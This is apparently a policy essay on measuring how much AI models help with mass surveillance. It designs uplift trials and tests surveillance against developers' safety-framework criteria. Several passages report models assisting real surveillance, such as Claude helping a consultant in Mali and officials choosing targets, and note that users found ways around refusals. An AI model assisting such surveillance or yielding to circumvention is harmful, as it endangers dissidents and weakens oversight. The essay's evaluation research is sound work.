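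The task should cover the stage where the actor gets stuck. For the city, analysts might compile a file on each resident with their address, employer, closest contacts and any links to a banned party. The instructions should specify which records the analysts start with, what a finished file contains and how accurate it must be.

The trial should also include connecting the databases, because an agent may help most with that step. A trial that started with connected databases would miss the kind of help that Claude gave the consultant in Mali.

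### The baseline

The choice of baseline can change the result more than the choice of model. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) shows how much the baseline matters by estimating what US federal agents would spend to track one suspect continuously for 28 days using different older methods.

| Method | Cost over 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $184,800 | $275.00 |
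| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

The five cars need five agents at $50 an hour each, plus $5 an hour to run each car. The GPS figure is $200 for the agents' time to fit and remove the device, plus a $40 monthly fee.

Tracking a phone is 6,160 times cheaper than following someone with five cars, but only eight times cheaper than using GPS. Both figures are correct, but someone could use the second to argue that phone tracking changed little. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation of technology. They put GPS and phone tracking in the same generation, so they compare both with the beeper.

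A surveillance trial can compare a new model with the tools of 2021, which OpenAI uses as its baseline for biological weapons, or with the tools available today, which include open-weight language models. The comparison with 2021 measures how far AI has changed the threat. If a developer reported only that result, it could exaggerate what its safeguards would achieve, because people could still use today's other tools. The comparison with today's tools measures how much the developer could prevent by withholding its new model, but used alone it could overlook risk creep, in which successive models each add a little risk.

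Whichever date the developer picks, the analysts need good tools and enough training to use them. Otherwise the trial will exaggerate the model's uplift. Lermen and colleagues' test of linking accounts may have done this, because its baseline was a method designed for film ratings.

### The outcome

The most direct measure is how many people an analyst can monitor in an hour:

uplift = people correctly monitored per analyst-hour with the model ÷ people correctly monitored per analyst-hour without it

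The two figures must be measured at the same precision and recall. In the file-compiling task, precision is the share of facts in the files that are true, and recall is the share of required facts that the files contain. Suppose that without the model, analysts complete four files a day at 95% precision, and with it they complete 160 a day at 70% precision. The uplift would appear to be 40-fold, but some of that gain comes from accepting less accurate files.

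One solution is to set a standard in advance, such as 95% precision and 80% recall, and time the work until it meets that standard. Researchers would check a random sample from each batch of files and return the whole batch if the sample failed. If analysts without the model never met the standard, researchers couldn't calculate a ratio. They should then report that the model made a new kind of monitoring possible, which is more worrying than a high ratio.

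The right standard of accuracy depends on the actor. Police need accurate files to convince a court, but a government that is content to frighten people may accept that three facts in ten are wrong and won't spend time correcting them. If a model is fast but error-prone, its uplift will be greatest for governments that tolerate the most errors, and a trial that uses only a court's standard would understate that danger. The trial should therefore measure uplift at both a high and a low standard, and hold both sides of each comparison to the same standard.

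Researchers also have to time the analysts, whereas Cavasin and colleagues timed only the computer.

Analyst-hours are a poor measure of an agent that works almost alone. If it needed one minute of an analyst's time for every thousand files, its uplift would be enormous, even if the computing cost more than the analysts it replaced. A second measure avoids this:

cost uplift = cost per person correctly monitored without the model ÷ cost per person correctly monitored with it

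The cost should include pay, computing, bought data, software, set-up and error correction. Bankston and Soltani left out equipment, because agencies spread its cost over many cases. They also left out the time agents spend reviewing the location data, because they were comparing only the cost of collecting it. In the example city, reviewing is the main difficulty. Adding ten hours of review per suspect at $50 an hour would bring the cost to $185,300 for the five cars and $740 for the GPS device, making GPS 250 times cheaper instead of 770 times.

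Bankston and Soltani also point out that the cost of tracking each target approaches zero as the number of targets grows. That is true of collecting the data, but the cost of reviewing it normally rises with every extra target. A language model that did the reviewing could lower that cost too.

### Three groups of analysts

The trial should randomly assign analysts to three groups:

- The tools group has the specialised software that the city could already buy.
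- The model group has the same software and a general model that answers questions.
- The agent group has the same software and an agent that can search the databases, write and run programs, and work through many files unsupervised.

Comparing the model group with the tools group measures what a chatbot adds. Comparing the agent group with the model group measures what the agent adds beyond that, which could be most of the uplift if the hardest part is connecting databases.

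*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends also testing the AI alone, to find out whether people contribute anything or just pass on its output. This would take little extra work. Zhang and colleagues found that in biology, models working alone often beat the novices using them. If a surveillance agent also did better without analysts, testing them only together would understate the uplift, because a government would eventually discover that the agent works better alone.

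Analysts in the same office share tips, so someone in the tools group could learn a trick that a colleague got from the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends considering such contact when deciding whether to randomise individuals or groups. The city's analysts work together, so assigning whole teams would be more realistic, though the trial would then need more people.

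The number of analysts a trial needs depends mainly on the size of the uplift it has to detect. Suppose analysts work separately and about two-thirds of them are within a factor of 1.65 of the typical speed. At the strict significance level of 0.005 that the guidelines recommend for new causal claims, the trial would need about 18 analysts in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling in speed, and about 170 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 25% improvement. A developer worried only about large jumps could therefore run a fairly small trial.

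Some actors already have files and want better ones. Gupta and colleagues tested the equivalent case in attack planning by having one group plan an attack without the model on the first day and revise the plan with it on the second. A second group planned only without the model, and a third only with it. They could then separate "generative" uplift, for plans made from scratch, from "revisionist" uplift, for improvements to existing plans. In at least one type of attack, the two moved in opposite directions. A surveillance trial could similarly have the tools group spend a final day improving its files with the model. For a state with mature databases, that result would be more relevant than how fast the model could build files from scratch.

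### Invented residents and real volunteers

Gupta and colleagues had to ask experts how likely each plan was to succeed, since nobody could safely carry one out. Surveillance researchers can instead run the whole task on fictional people. For example, they could generate a city of a million residents with addresses, jobs, friends, phone records and social media posts. Because they would know the truth about every resident, they could calculate precision and recall exactly.

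The analysts might compile files on only 2,000 of these residents, but they should have to search the records of all one million. Telling apart people who share a name and a year of birth is a large part of the work, and there are many such people in a city of a million but few in a population of 2,000.

Invented data tends to be too clean. Real records contain misspelled names, old addresses, cameras set to the wrong time, and phones that family members share. Language models may also find it easier to interpret posts that another language model wrote. Results on real and invented data could therefore differ greatly. Wen and Li could verify matches for a far smaller share of real interviews than of synthetic ones, although they used a smaller model for the real ones. Researchers can add errors to the invented records, but they have to guess which errors matter.

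Volunteers could provide real data by letting analysts follow them for a month through their phones, public posts and a set of cameras. The volunteers could then check the files for mistakes. However, their friends and relatives would appear in the same messages and footage without having agreed to it. The researchers would have to remove or blur these people, which would make the social graph incomplete. Volunteers are also probably less secretive than dissidents, so they would be easier to monitor.

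A reasonable compromise is to run the main trial on invented residents and a small one on volunteers. If the model's uplift were similar in both, developers could use the invented city to test later models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls for such validation studies to establish when success on a safe substitute task predicts success on the dangerous one.

The agent group will also build working surveillance software, which would probably run just as well on a real city's records. The researchers should keep it offline and delete it afterwards.

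### Lessons from the biological trials

The largest laboratory trial nearly failed because the tasks were too hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with language models to complete the core sequence of tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The intermediate steps were more informative, with the language-model group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored.

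A surveillance trial should likewise measure each stage separately, including how many records the analysts linked, how many people they identified, and how many files they finished. It would be less likely to have the same problem, because each analyst would produce dozens of files instead of a single success or failure.

Recording the steps helps only if researchers score them properly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, in which participants had to choose DNA fragments at a computer and then assemble them by hand. In the original scoring, 56 participants with language models had requested the right fragments but only 12 had completed the task, so most of them appeared to have failed at the laboratory work.

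In fact, many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the laboratory work could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%. Bad advice from the models was a major obstacle, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

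A careless scorer could easily make the same error with surveillance, counting it as a success if an agent suggests 20 owners for an anonymous account and one of them is right. Success should depend on which name the analyst writes in the file. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends observing participants directly while they work. In an office, researchers could do much of this by recording each analyst's screen.

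Keeping AI away from the comparison group is also difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the participants' devices and on the network, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI. A surveillance trial would also have to check the specialised software, since vendors may have built language models into it. Researchers using a 2021 baseline would need to find old versions of the software or switch those features off.

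Models can also change during a trial. Two new ones became available to Hong and colleagues' participants partway through the eight weeks. The guidelines for randomised trials recommend fixing the version so that the result applies to a known model, but the result may then be out of date by publication.

Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. In one of their tests of models working alone, Zhang and colleagues scored every refusal as zero. This reflects what an ordinary user would get on the first attempt, but it can understate what the model can do. Users may also find ways around refusals. Among Zhang and colleagues' participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

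OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available supporting software. A surveillance trial should use such a version to decide whether the model is dangerous. The developer could then repeat the trial with its normal safeguards on, and the difference between the results would show how much uplift the safeguards remove. A compliance rate, such as the 60% of requests ChatGPT helped with in Hussain and Vincent's study, would not provide either result.

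Even if a model never refuses, its usefulness depends on how well people use it. In Hong and colleagues' study, all participants received four hours of training, yet about 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image. Photographs could have helped them find out what was going wrong. City analysts who used a model every day would get better at it, so a short trial probably underestimates what they would achieve after a year.

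Biological trials have also been slow and fairly expensive. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about every six months and using quicker tests for the models released in between. OpenAI's framework similarly combines automated tests for every model with "deep dives" that check whether those tests can be trusted. A surveillance trial needs no laboratory, and later rounds should be cheaper than the first because researchers could reuse the invented city.

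### From the trial to the whole city

The times in this example are invented. Suppose analysts in a trial need two hours to compile a file on one resident by hand and three minutes with a new model, so the uplift is 40. For the city's million residents, the work falls from 2,000,000 analyst-hours to 50,000. The 200 analysts work 320,000 hours a year between them, so they would finish in about eight weeks instead of 6.25 years. The first files compiled by hand would be badly out of date before the analysts finished the last. With the model, they could redo every file six times a year.

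Working by hand is a weak baseline, though. Suppose specialised software already cuts the time to 20 minutes. The model's files also contain errors. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each file, and one file in ten needs another 30 minutes of corrections, the average rises from three minutes to 11:

3 + 5 + (0.1 × 30) = 11

| Method | Minutes per resident | Analyst-hours for the city | Time for 200 analysts |
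|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 120 | 2,000,000 | 6.25 years |
| Specialised software | 20 | 333,000 | 12.5 months |
| Model, without checking | 3 | 50,000 | 8 weeks |
| Model, with checking and corrections | 11 | 183,000 | 30 weeks |

If the files made by hand and with the software already meet the required standard, they should be compared with the model's corrected files. The uplift is then about 11 over working by hand and 1.8 over the software. If a free open-weight model could produce a file in five minutes with as many errors, its corrected files would take 13 minutes each, and the new model's uplift over it would be only 1.2. The same model can therefore have an uplift of 40 or 1.2, depending on the baseline and whether the time spent correcting errors is counted.

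A repressive government might skip the checking. It would have its files in eight weeks, but 100,000 of them would need correcting. For this government, the time measured for the software should also exclude checking. If analysts could produce equally inaccurate files with the software in ten minutes each, the model's uplift would be 3.3.

Cost uplift varies between countries because wages differ. If an analyst costs $50 an hour and the model costs $3 per file, a file costs $100 by hand and about $12 with the model, including corrections, so the cost uplift is about eight. If an analyst costs $5 an hour, the same file costs $10 by hand and $3.92 with the model, so the cost uplift is 2.6. Governments with cheap labour would save less money, although they might still value the speed, or having fewer people who could leak information.

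These figures apply only to compiling files, which is one part of monitoring a population. Suppose the city wants the police to visit the 1% of residents whose files look most suspicious, and the police can make 50 visits a day. The 10,000 visits would take 200 days, or about 29 weeks. Even if the visits began as soon as the first files were ready, the project would still take about 29 weeks, down from 6.25 years, so the uplift would be about 11 instead of 40. A model that compiled files twice as fast would not increase this uplift, because the visits would still take 29 weeks.

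An average across the stages would hide a bottleneck. If a model made five of the six stages of monitoring ten times as fast and left the sixth unchanged, the average uplift would be 8.5. But if the sixth stage was already the slowest, the city would not monitor anyone sooner. The trial should therefore report the uplift for each stage, and the developer should combine the results using the staff and equipment the actor has.

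### The alarm level

Bankston and Soltani offer a candidate for the alarm level. They propose that a new tracking technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the US Constitution protects, if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. They concede that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but argue that courts could apply it easily. By their estimates, the beeper was only 2.6 times cheaper than the five cars it replaced, so it would not have met this test. GPS was about 295 times cheaper than the beeper and would have met it.

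If developers borrowed the tenfold rule for AI, the result would depend on the baseline they chose. In the profiling example, the model with corrections would meet the threshold when compared with working by hand, but not when compared with specialised software.

A ratio also leaves out how much surveillance the actor ends up with. A tenfold uplift lets a group that can monitor five people monitor 50, while a much smaller uplift could let a city monitor everyone. Suppose the developer considers it dangerous for 200 analysts to be able to profile all million residents within a year. The analysts would have to average 19.2 minutes per file. With specialised software they take 20 minutes, so a model with an uplift of only 1.05 over that software would be enough to reach the developer's threshold.

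It would be odd for that last small step alone to set off the alarm. The alarm could instead require both that the actor can now monitor a whole population within a set time and that the model contributed a substantial part of that ability. With a one-year limit and a minimum uplift of 1.5 over specialised software, the model in the example would set off the alarm even after corrections.

Gupta and colleagues also required improvements to be statistically significant and to amount to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for plans made from scratch and for revised plans. Only the help with radiological weapons passed, although experts had judged at least 19% of the plans in every category to reflect expert-level instruction. High-quality advice is therefore a poor substitute for a measurement of uplift. But a surveillance test should not require improvement in both new and existing work,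 since a model that only helped new actors start from nothing, or only helped established ones improve their files, could still be dangerous.

Statistical significance is also an awkward basis for a safety decision. It guards against false alarms, but a developer about to release a model should worry more about missing a real effect. A small, noisy trial will rarely find anything significant, so a company could pass by running a bad trial. It would be safer to clear a model only if the whole range of plausible results lies below the alarm level. Hong and colleagues' best estimate was only 1.4, but their range was 0.74 to 2.62, so this rule would have cleared the models at an alarm level of three but not at two.

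The developer should also leave some margin. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it after release. If the developer expected better software to double the uplift within a year, it would have to set the threshold at half the level it considered dangerous.

Deciding how much uplift is dangerous is harder, because harm may not rise in proportion to uplift. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Before a surveillance trial, a developer could similarly ask people who study repression how many more people a given government would monitor, and how many more it would arrest,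 if its analysts became five times as productive. Their answers would be guesses, and would probably differ a great deal between a government short of analysts and one short of police.

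## Does surveillance meet the tests for inclusion?

A developer that could measure surveillance uplift accurately would still have to decide whether surveillance belongs in its framework. OpenAI's five criteria are the most precise rules for making that decision, but the result differs depending on the actor. OpenAI does not appear to have published an assessment of surveillance against these criteria, so the verdicts in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far.

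| Actor | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a mature system | Yes | Poorly | Possibly | In part | Possibly |
| State without one | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Agency in a democracy | Yes, if legal limits fail | In part | Only if it leads to a seizure of power | Probably | Not while courts and elections work |
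| Company or shop | No | Yes | No | Slightly | No |
| Private group | Only for small numbers of victims | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for the people it names |

No actor clearly meets all five criteria. A state that doesn't yet have a mature surveillance system comes closest.

### Plausible and measurable

To be plausible, a risk needs only a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. In Xinjiang, the authorities monitored the population and detained up to a million people, and Chinese officials elsewhere have since used Claude to pick possible targets for "control". Nobody appears to have shown that a general model led to a detention that would not have happened anyway, but the criterion does not require this. OpenAI also accepts that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

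The path still exists in a democracy, but it is longer because an agency needs legal authority and may have to answer to a court. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems for purposes such as surveillance and predictive policing, treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can appear under any form of government. A shop has no realistic path to thousands of deaths. An extremist network might use a model to find and kill a few of its critics, which would be terrible but far below OpenAI's bar.

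A risk is measurable only if tests closely track its potential for harm. A trial with invented residents would measure how many files the analysts completed, but not whether a government had enough police to act on them, or wanted to. Biological tests have the same gap, since a virology score doesn't measure anyone's intent to release a virus. OpenAI also accepts productivity as a measure in its threshold for AI research, so it could hardly object on principle to using productivity here.

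Establishing the baseline is a bigger obstacle. A developer can buy the software a newcomer would buy and download the tools an extremist would use, but it can't find out what surveillance systems China's security ministries already run. Intelligence agencies in democracies are nearly as secretive. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons risk partly because nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting, and much the same is true of the most advanced surveillance systems.

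Measurement is therefore easiest for shops and small groups, which would do the least damage, and hardest for the most powerful states. A state without a mature surveillance system is a useful exception, because it could do enormous harm but its baseline is easier to measure, since most of it can be bought commercially.

### Net new and hard to undo

One common objection is that governments already have the tools. Ball supplies some of the best evidence for this, though the situation alarms him. He argues that all the technology for pervasive surveillance exists and is widely used, leaving only questions of policy and budgets. The philosopher Seth Lazar told him that people still enjoy their liberal rights only through "the good fortune of incompetence".

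However, the technology Ball has in mind includes language models far stronger than those available in 2021, the year OpenAI suggests for the comparison. And if budgets are the remaining limit, models that make analysis cheaper still count, because the criterion also covers cost.

How much a frontier model adds depends on the actor. Xinjiang's system already covered every stage of monitoring in 2017, but it needed many officials to visit homes and sort out false alarms. A model could replace some of that labour, so the uplift there is partial. The consultant in Mali is better evidence of uplift, because one person built what would once have taken a team. Private groups gain most clearly from deanonymisation, which costs a few dollars per account. A shop can already buy face recognition, so a model would mainly help it save on setup.

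Most surveillance fails the first half of the last criterion, immediacy, because fear and self-censorship build up over years. The exception is when a private group publishes an anonymous critic's name and address. This puts the critic in danger immediately, and nobody can make the information secret again.

The second half of the test is whether anyone could remedy the harm. An employee whose company has spied on her can sue, and a regulator can order the company to delete its records. Voters in a democracy can end a surveillance programme if they know about it and elections remain fair. In a repressive state, people may have no such remedy, and surveillance could prevent them from ever getting one.

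### The entrenchment argument

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and informers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, leak information or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing those people with systems loyal to one person or a small group. Even without military AI, they write, loyal systems inside a government could make it much better at surveillance, censorship and targeting opponents, which could lead to a coup by the head of state. The new rulers could then defeat a strike by replacing the strikers with AI, and eventually replace their own supporters too.

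A surveillance programme that needs fewer people has fewer who could leak its secrets. Suppose each person working on it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking each year. At the Stasi's ratio of staff and informers to population, a city of a million would have about 17,500 such people and, on average, 17 or 18 leaks a year. If 200 analysts could do the same work with AI, the average would fall to one leak every five years. The real fall would be smaller, because the police who make the arrests can also leak.

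In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those humans will be. He also expects surveillance to become far more powerful. He imagines an AI that reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could then find groups of disloyal citizens and "stamp them out before they grow".

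The evidence so far falls well short of that. If a government used GPT-4o to search for members of a small banned party, most of the people flagged would not be members, even if it used only the model's most confident guesses about people's politics. Facial recognition in China reduced unrest but did not prevent it, which is far from making a government impossible to remove. Davidson and colleagues say they are describing AI that surpasses top human experts, far beyond the models of early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the scenario also requires governments to put them in charge of important work.

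East Germany is a difficult case for the entrenchment argument. Its government fell in 1989, just after the Stasi had reached roughly its greatest size. If the most intensive human surveillance in modern history couldn't save a government, better surveillance might not either. Defenders of the argument can answer that the Stasi relied on people, whose loyalty a government would no longer need if it automated surveillance. But until machines can also make arrests, a ruler still needs obedient police, so surveillance is only one part of what could entrench a government. Amodei's list of worries also includes autonomous weapons, propaganda and AI strategic advice.

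A gradual harm is less urgent only if people can notice it and still have the power to stop it. Surveillance threatens both conditions, because a government can keep it secret and use it against whoever objects. Amodei suggests that someone might take over a country using only AI surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when others could see what was happening and react.

Even so, the claim that entrenchment could be permanent is supported mainly by reasoning about future AI. That reasoning justifies a "possibly" under irremediability in the two rows for states, but not a "yes".

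### Deaths and dollars

Surveillance has most trouble with OpenAI's severity criterion, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Suppose a government uses AI to select a million people and detains them for a year. If each would otherwise have produced $5,000 worth of goods and services, the economy loses $5 billion. That is one-fortieth of $200 billion, about the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. The same detentions would exceed the threshold for grave injuries hundreds of times over if imprisonment counted as one, but OpenAI's definition leaves that unclear.

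OpenAI has a principled reason for setting a high bar, which is to give the gravest risks the attention they deserve. Measuring harm in deaths and dollars also has advantages, because these units are comparable across very different risks, are hard to exaggerate, and don't require a company to judge political systems.

But OpenAI doesn't apply these units consistently. Its explanation of the Critical threshold for biological weapons refers to millions of deaths. For AI that improves itself, it gives no estimate of casualties and refers instead to progress that outpaces oversight and threatens human control of the AI system. OpenAI is presumably right to track this, because people who lose control of an AI may be unable to prevent whatever it does next. People who lose control of their government may be similarly unable to stop it, though usually in one country rather than everywhere.

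Being able to count a harm also helps less in practice than it seems to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Companies generally judge whether a terrible outcome is credible, rather than calculating how many deaths they expect a model to cause and comparing the result with a limit. They could make the same judgment about mass detention.

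OpenAI's Model Spec places mass surveillance among "critical and high severity harms", so the company evidently thinks surveillance can be severe by measures other than deaths. Setting a high threshold for severity is principled, but counting only deaths and economic damage seems mostly a matter of convenience.

### Anthropic's wording and Google's precedent

Anthropic has no such units, only broad examples such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Taken literally, that phrase fits surveillance badly. Successful surveillance makes a government more stable, so the danger is that a bad one lasts, and this may happen in one country without threatening any other.

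Surveillance could still qualify in two ways. One is that Anthropic gives destabilisation only as an example, so another harm of the same gravity could count. The other is that surveillance by the largest powers could do enough harm. Amodei fears a global totalitarian dictatorship, but he also describes a world divided into rival autocracies, each able to repress its own people indefinitely. He argues that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. It would be strange to believe that and consider the harm too small for the policy. On this reading, Anthropic could cover surveillance by a major power, but probably not by a small state and certainly not by a shop.

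Yet Amodei left surveillance out of the law he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). The law would require outside testing of powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only because of those risks. Amodei wants to deal with surveillance through civil liberties law instead, for example by stopping American agencies from buying bulk data that companies have collected.

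Davidson and colleagues also favour measures other than a threshold. Their main recommendations to developers include rules in model specifications and government contracts, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing information about what models can do. Only the last resembles part of a capability threshold. Wen and Li's call for developers to test for re-identification before release is still the closest to a direct proposal for one. So two of the most forceful warnings about AI and political power strongly support the view that surveillance is dangerous, but offer much less support for the view that a threshold is the best response.

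Surveillance could most easily be included by following the precedent of manipulation, for which Google set an exploratory threshold even though it considered the harm relatively slow and open to social defences.

Surveillance is also slow, but the defences against it are weaker. People can learn to distrust a persuasive chatbot, but they can't easily avoid every camera or stop all their friends from mentioning them online. By Google's reasoning, these weaker defences would justify at least as much protection against surveillance as against manipulation. Google also considers past misuse when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and companies have documented many attempts to use models for surveillance.

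The three companies could therefore reach different decisions from the same evidence. OpenAI would probably keep surveillance off its tracked list, Anthropic could justify including it for major powers, and Google could set an exploratory threshold or use its lower tier for significant harm.

### Ordinary uses

Anthropic's own policy illustrates why surveillance is hard to restrict. As AI takes over more of Anthropic's research, the company plans to log all critical AI-development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, including its human employees. This large-scale workplace monitoring is meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a repressive employer could use much the same software to find union organisers.

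Biology and cybersecurity are also dual-use, and OpenAI describes the benefits of each alongside the dangers. But developers can block a fairly narrow set of dangerous biological requests while still helping with most research. They have no equivalent set of surveillance requests to block, because merging two databases is the same task whether the records belong to a hospital or a secret police force.

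This is a strong argument against training models to refuse every task that could help with surveillance, but a much weaker one against measuring how much they help, since testing a model doesn't stop anyone from using it. It also supports safeguards that depend on who the customer is and how many people the system covers. However, *From Democracies to Autocracies* compared real systems and found that fragmented ones can contribute to authoritarianism as centralised ones do, and escape oversight because they are decentralised. If the example city bought camera analysis from one company, account matching from another and case files from a third, none of the companies might see that the city was monitoring everyone.

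Some people would object that even governments have legitimate uses for surveillance. Amodei accepts this for some of the AI tools he worries about, and supports giving AI to democratic intelligence and defence agencies. But he considers domestic mass surveillance "entirely illegitimate". A framework could make the same distinction and leave intelligence agencies free to investigate a foreign army or a named suspect. It would be harder to decide what to do about an agency that monitors an entire foreign population.

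### The cost of a longer list

Each risk added to a framework takes staff and time away from the others. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own framework, Amodei writes that when a company commits to a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that turn out to matter very little may take up 95% of its compliance effort. The figure is illustrative, and he wasn't writing about surveillance, but a company that expects to face a dangerous cyber model within months has good reason to take the point seriously.

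The same passage also supports the other side, because Amodei adds that companies discover that some of the biggest risks were never on their lists. A short list helps a company focus only if it contains the right risks, and the company can't know that without spending some effort on the ones it has left out. For surveillance, a modest first effort might consist of one trial and a few automated tests, with no new safeguards until the results were in.

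Leaving a risk off the list can also affect people outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as prominent risks that receive less emphasis because frameworks concentrate on a subset of dangers. Lawmakers have also built on the frameworks, as GovAI notes, so a company's priorities can become the starting point for legislation. Voluntary frameworks are easier to change than laws, as Amodei notes, so they are a safer place to test a category that might prove useless.

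### Who should decide

AI companies are unelected, so a developer that refuses to supply a surveillance programme that a parliament has debated and approved is putting its own judgement above the voters'. OpenAI made a related point when it dropped persuasion, arguing that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework that accompanied Amodei's essay, would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but it is cautious about state power and warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

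This objection is weak in countries without free elections, because a company that declines to help an autocracy monitor its population isn't overriding a choice made by voters.

The objection is much stronger in a democracy, but it assumes that the law has kept up with technology. Amodei gives an example in which it hasn't. The US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently the recordings would have been almost useless, because nobody could have listened to them all. AI could transcribe them and combine them into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. Legislators never decided to permit that, because they had no reason to consider it.

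Governments also have a conflict of interest, because one that wants to monitor its opponents is a poor judge of whether it should be allowed to. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to use AI to seize power. But companies aren't neutral either. Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres, in that order. In June he concluded that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI.

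It would be reasonable for companies to measure what their models add to surveillance and publish the results, and for legislatures to set the limits on their own agencies. Voters would be better informed, and companies would not have the final say. A framework's strictest safeguards would then apply mainly to customers that no independent court or legislature can restrain.

### Studying surveillance before restricting it

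OpenAI's Research Categories offer a way to start without a binding threshold. They are for abilities that don't meet all five criteria but could "cause or contribute to severe harm". Surveillance doesn't kill people directly, but it can contribute to killings by helping a government find people it intends to kill. OpenAI could therefore study surveillance without changing its definition of severity.

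OpenAI also promises to share summaries of its research findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, periodically reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. Safeguards can still protect the public in the meantime. For example, OpenAI builds safeguards against dangerous requests about nuclear weapons, although it no longer tracks nuclear risks.

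The other companies could do something similar. Anthropic could add a surveillance trial to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it openly grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Google could describe a surveillance threshold as exploratory, as it already does with its manipulation threshold.

A company could also use a research category to neglect a problem. OpenAI sets no general deadline for finishing the research, and "where feasible" leaves it free to publish very little. It also introduced these categories in the same revision that dropped persuasion, and chose not to put persuasion in one. A company that was serious about surveillance would set a date for its first trial and say in advance which results would lead to a threshold and which would end the project. It could begin with a state that lacks a mature surveillance system, because the potential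 harm there is large and the baseline is easiest to reproduce.

Better measurements alone could not put surveillance on OpenAI's tracked list, however. Even if a trial showed that a model lets 200 analysts investigate a million people, surveillance would still fail the severity criterion unless it led to deaths, grave injuries or enormous financial losses. OpenAI would have to decide whether mass imprisonment is a grave injury, and whether people losing the ability to remove their government counts as severe harm. It could decide both before running any trial.

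## How to write the threshold and what safeguards could follow

A surveillance threshold needs to be precise enough that two people reading the same test results would agree on whether a model has crossed it. The two drafts here are illustrations with invented figures. One covers what a model can do, and the other covers how a customer uses it.

### Two sample thresholds

The capability draft relies on a trial with invented residents:

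> A model crosses the threshold if it meets two conditions. First, the developer cannot rule out that the model would let a state with 200 analysts per million residents, but no mature surveillance system, compile a file on every resident within a year. Second, the model cuts the analysts' time per file by at least a third compared with specialised software alone. The developer runs the trial at 95% precision and again at 70%, both at 80% recall, and the model crosses the threshold if it meets both conditions at either level of precision.

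The one-year limit is 19.2 analyst-minutes per file. In the earlier example, a file took 20 minutes with specialised software and 11 with the model, including corrections, so the model would cross the threshold. The words "cannot rule out" guard against weak trials, and the lower precision standard covers governments that tolerate wrong files. The draft still needs a cost limit. An agent that took none of the analysts' time but cost $1,000 per file would cross the threshold, although few cities could spend the $1 billion required.

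The usage draft looks at the customer instead:

> A customer crosses the threshold if it gives a model access to records on more than 100,000 people, or to more than 1,000 cameras in public places, and uses the model to identify, follow or score people without a specific reason to look for each one. A search for named people is exempt if it ends within 72 hours and the customer then deletes everything it compiled about anyone else.

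A customer has to meet both the scale condition and the purpose condition. A bank whose model answers questions from two million account holders meets only the scale condition, because it isn't using the model to look for anyone.

### Four test cases

Suppose police in the example city connect a model to all 10,000 cameras to look for a missing seven-year-old. The usage draft permits the search because the police have a specific reason to look for the child. But re-identification software has to process every passer-by before it can search for one of them. After the child is found, the police still have a searchable record of where everyone else went, so the deletion rule matters more than the 72-hour limit. The capability draft makes no distinction between these police and any other user of the model. If its safeguards included customer checks, the developer would need to approve police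 forces in advance, because a search for a missing child can't be delayed by a week.

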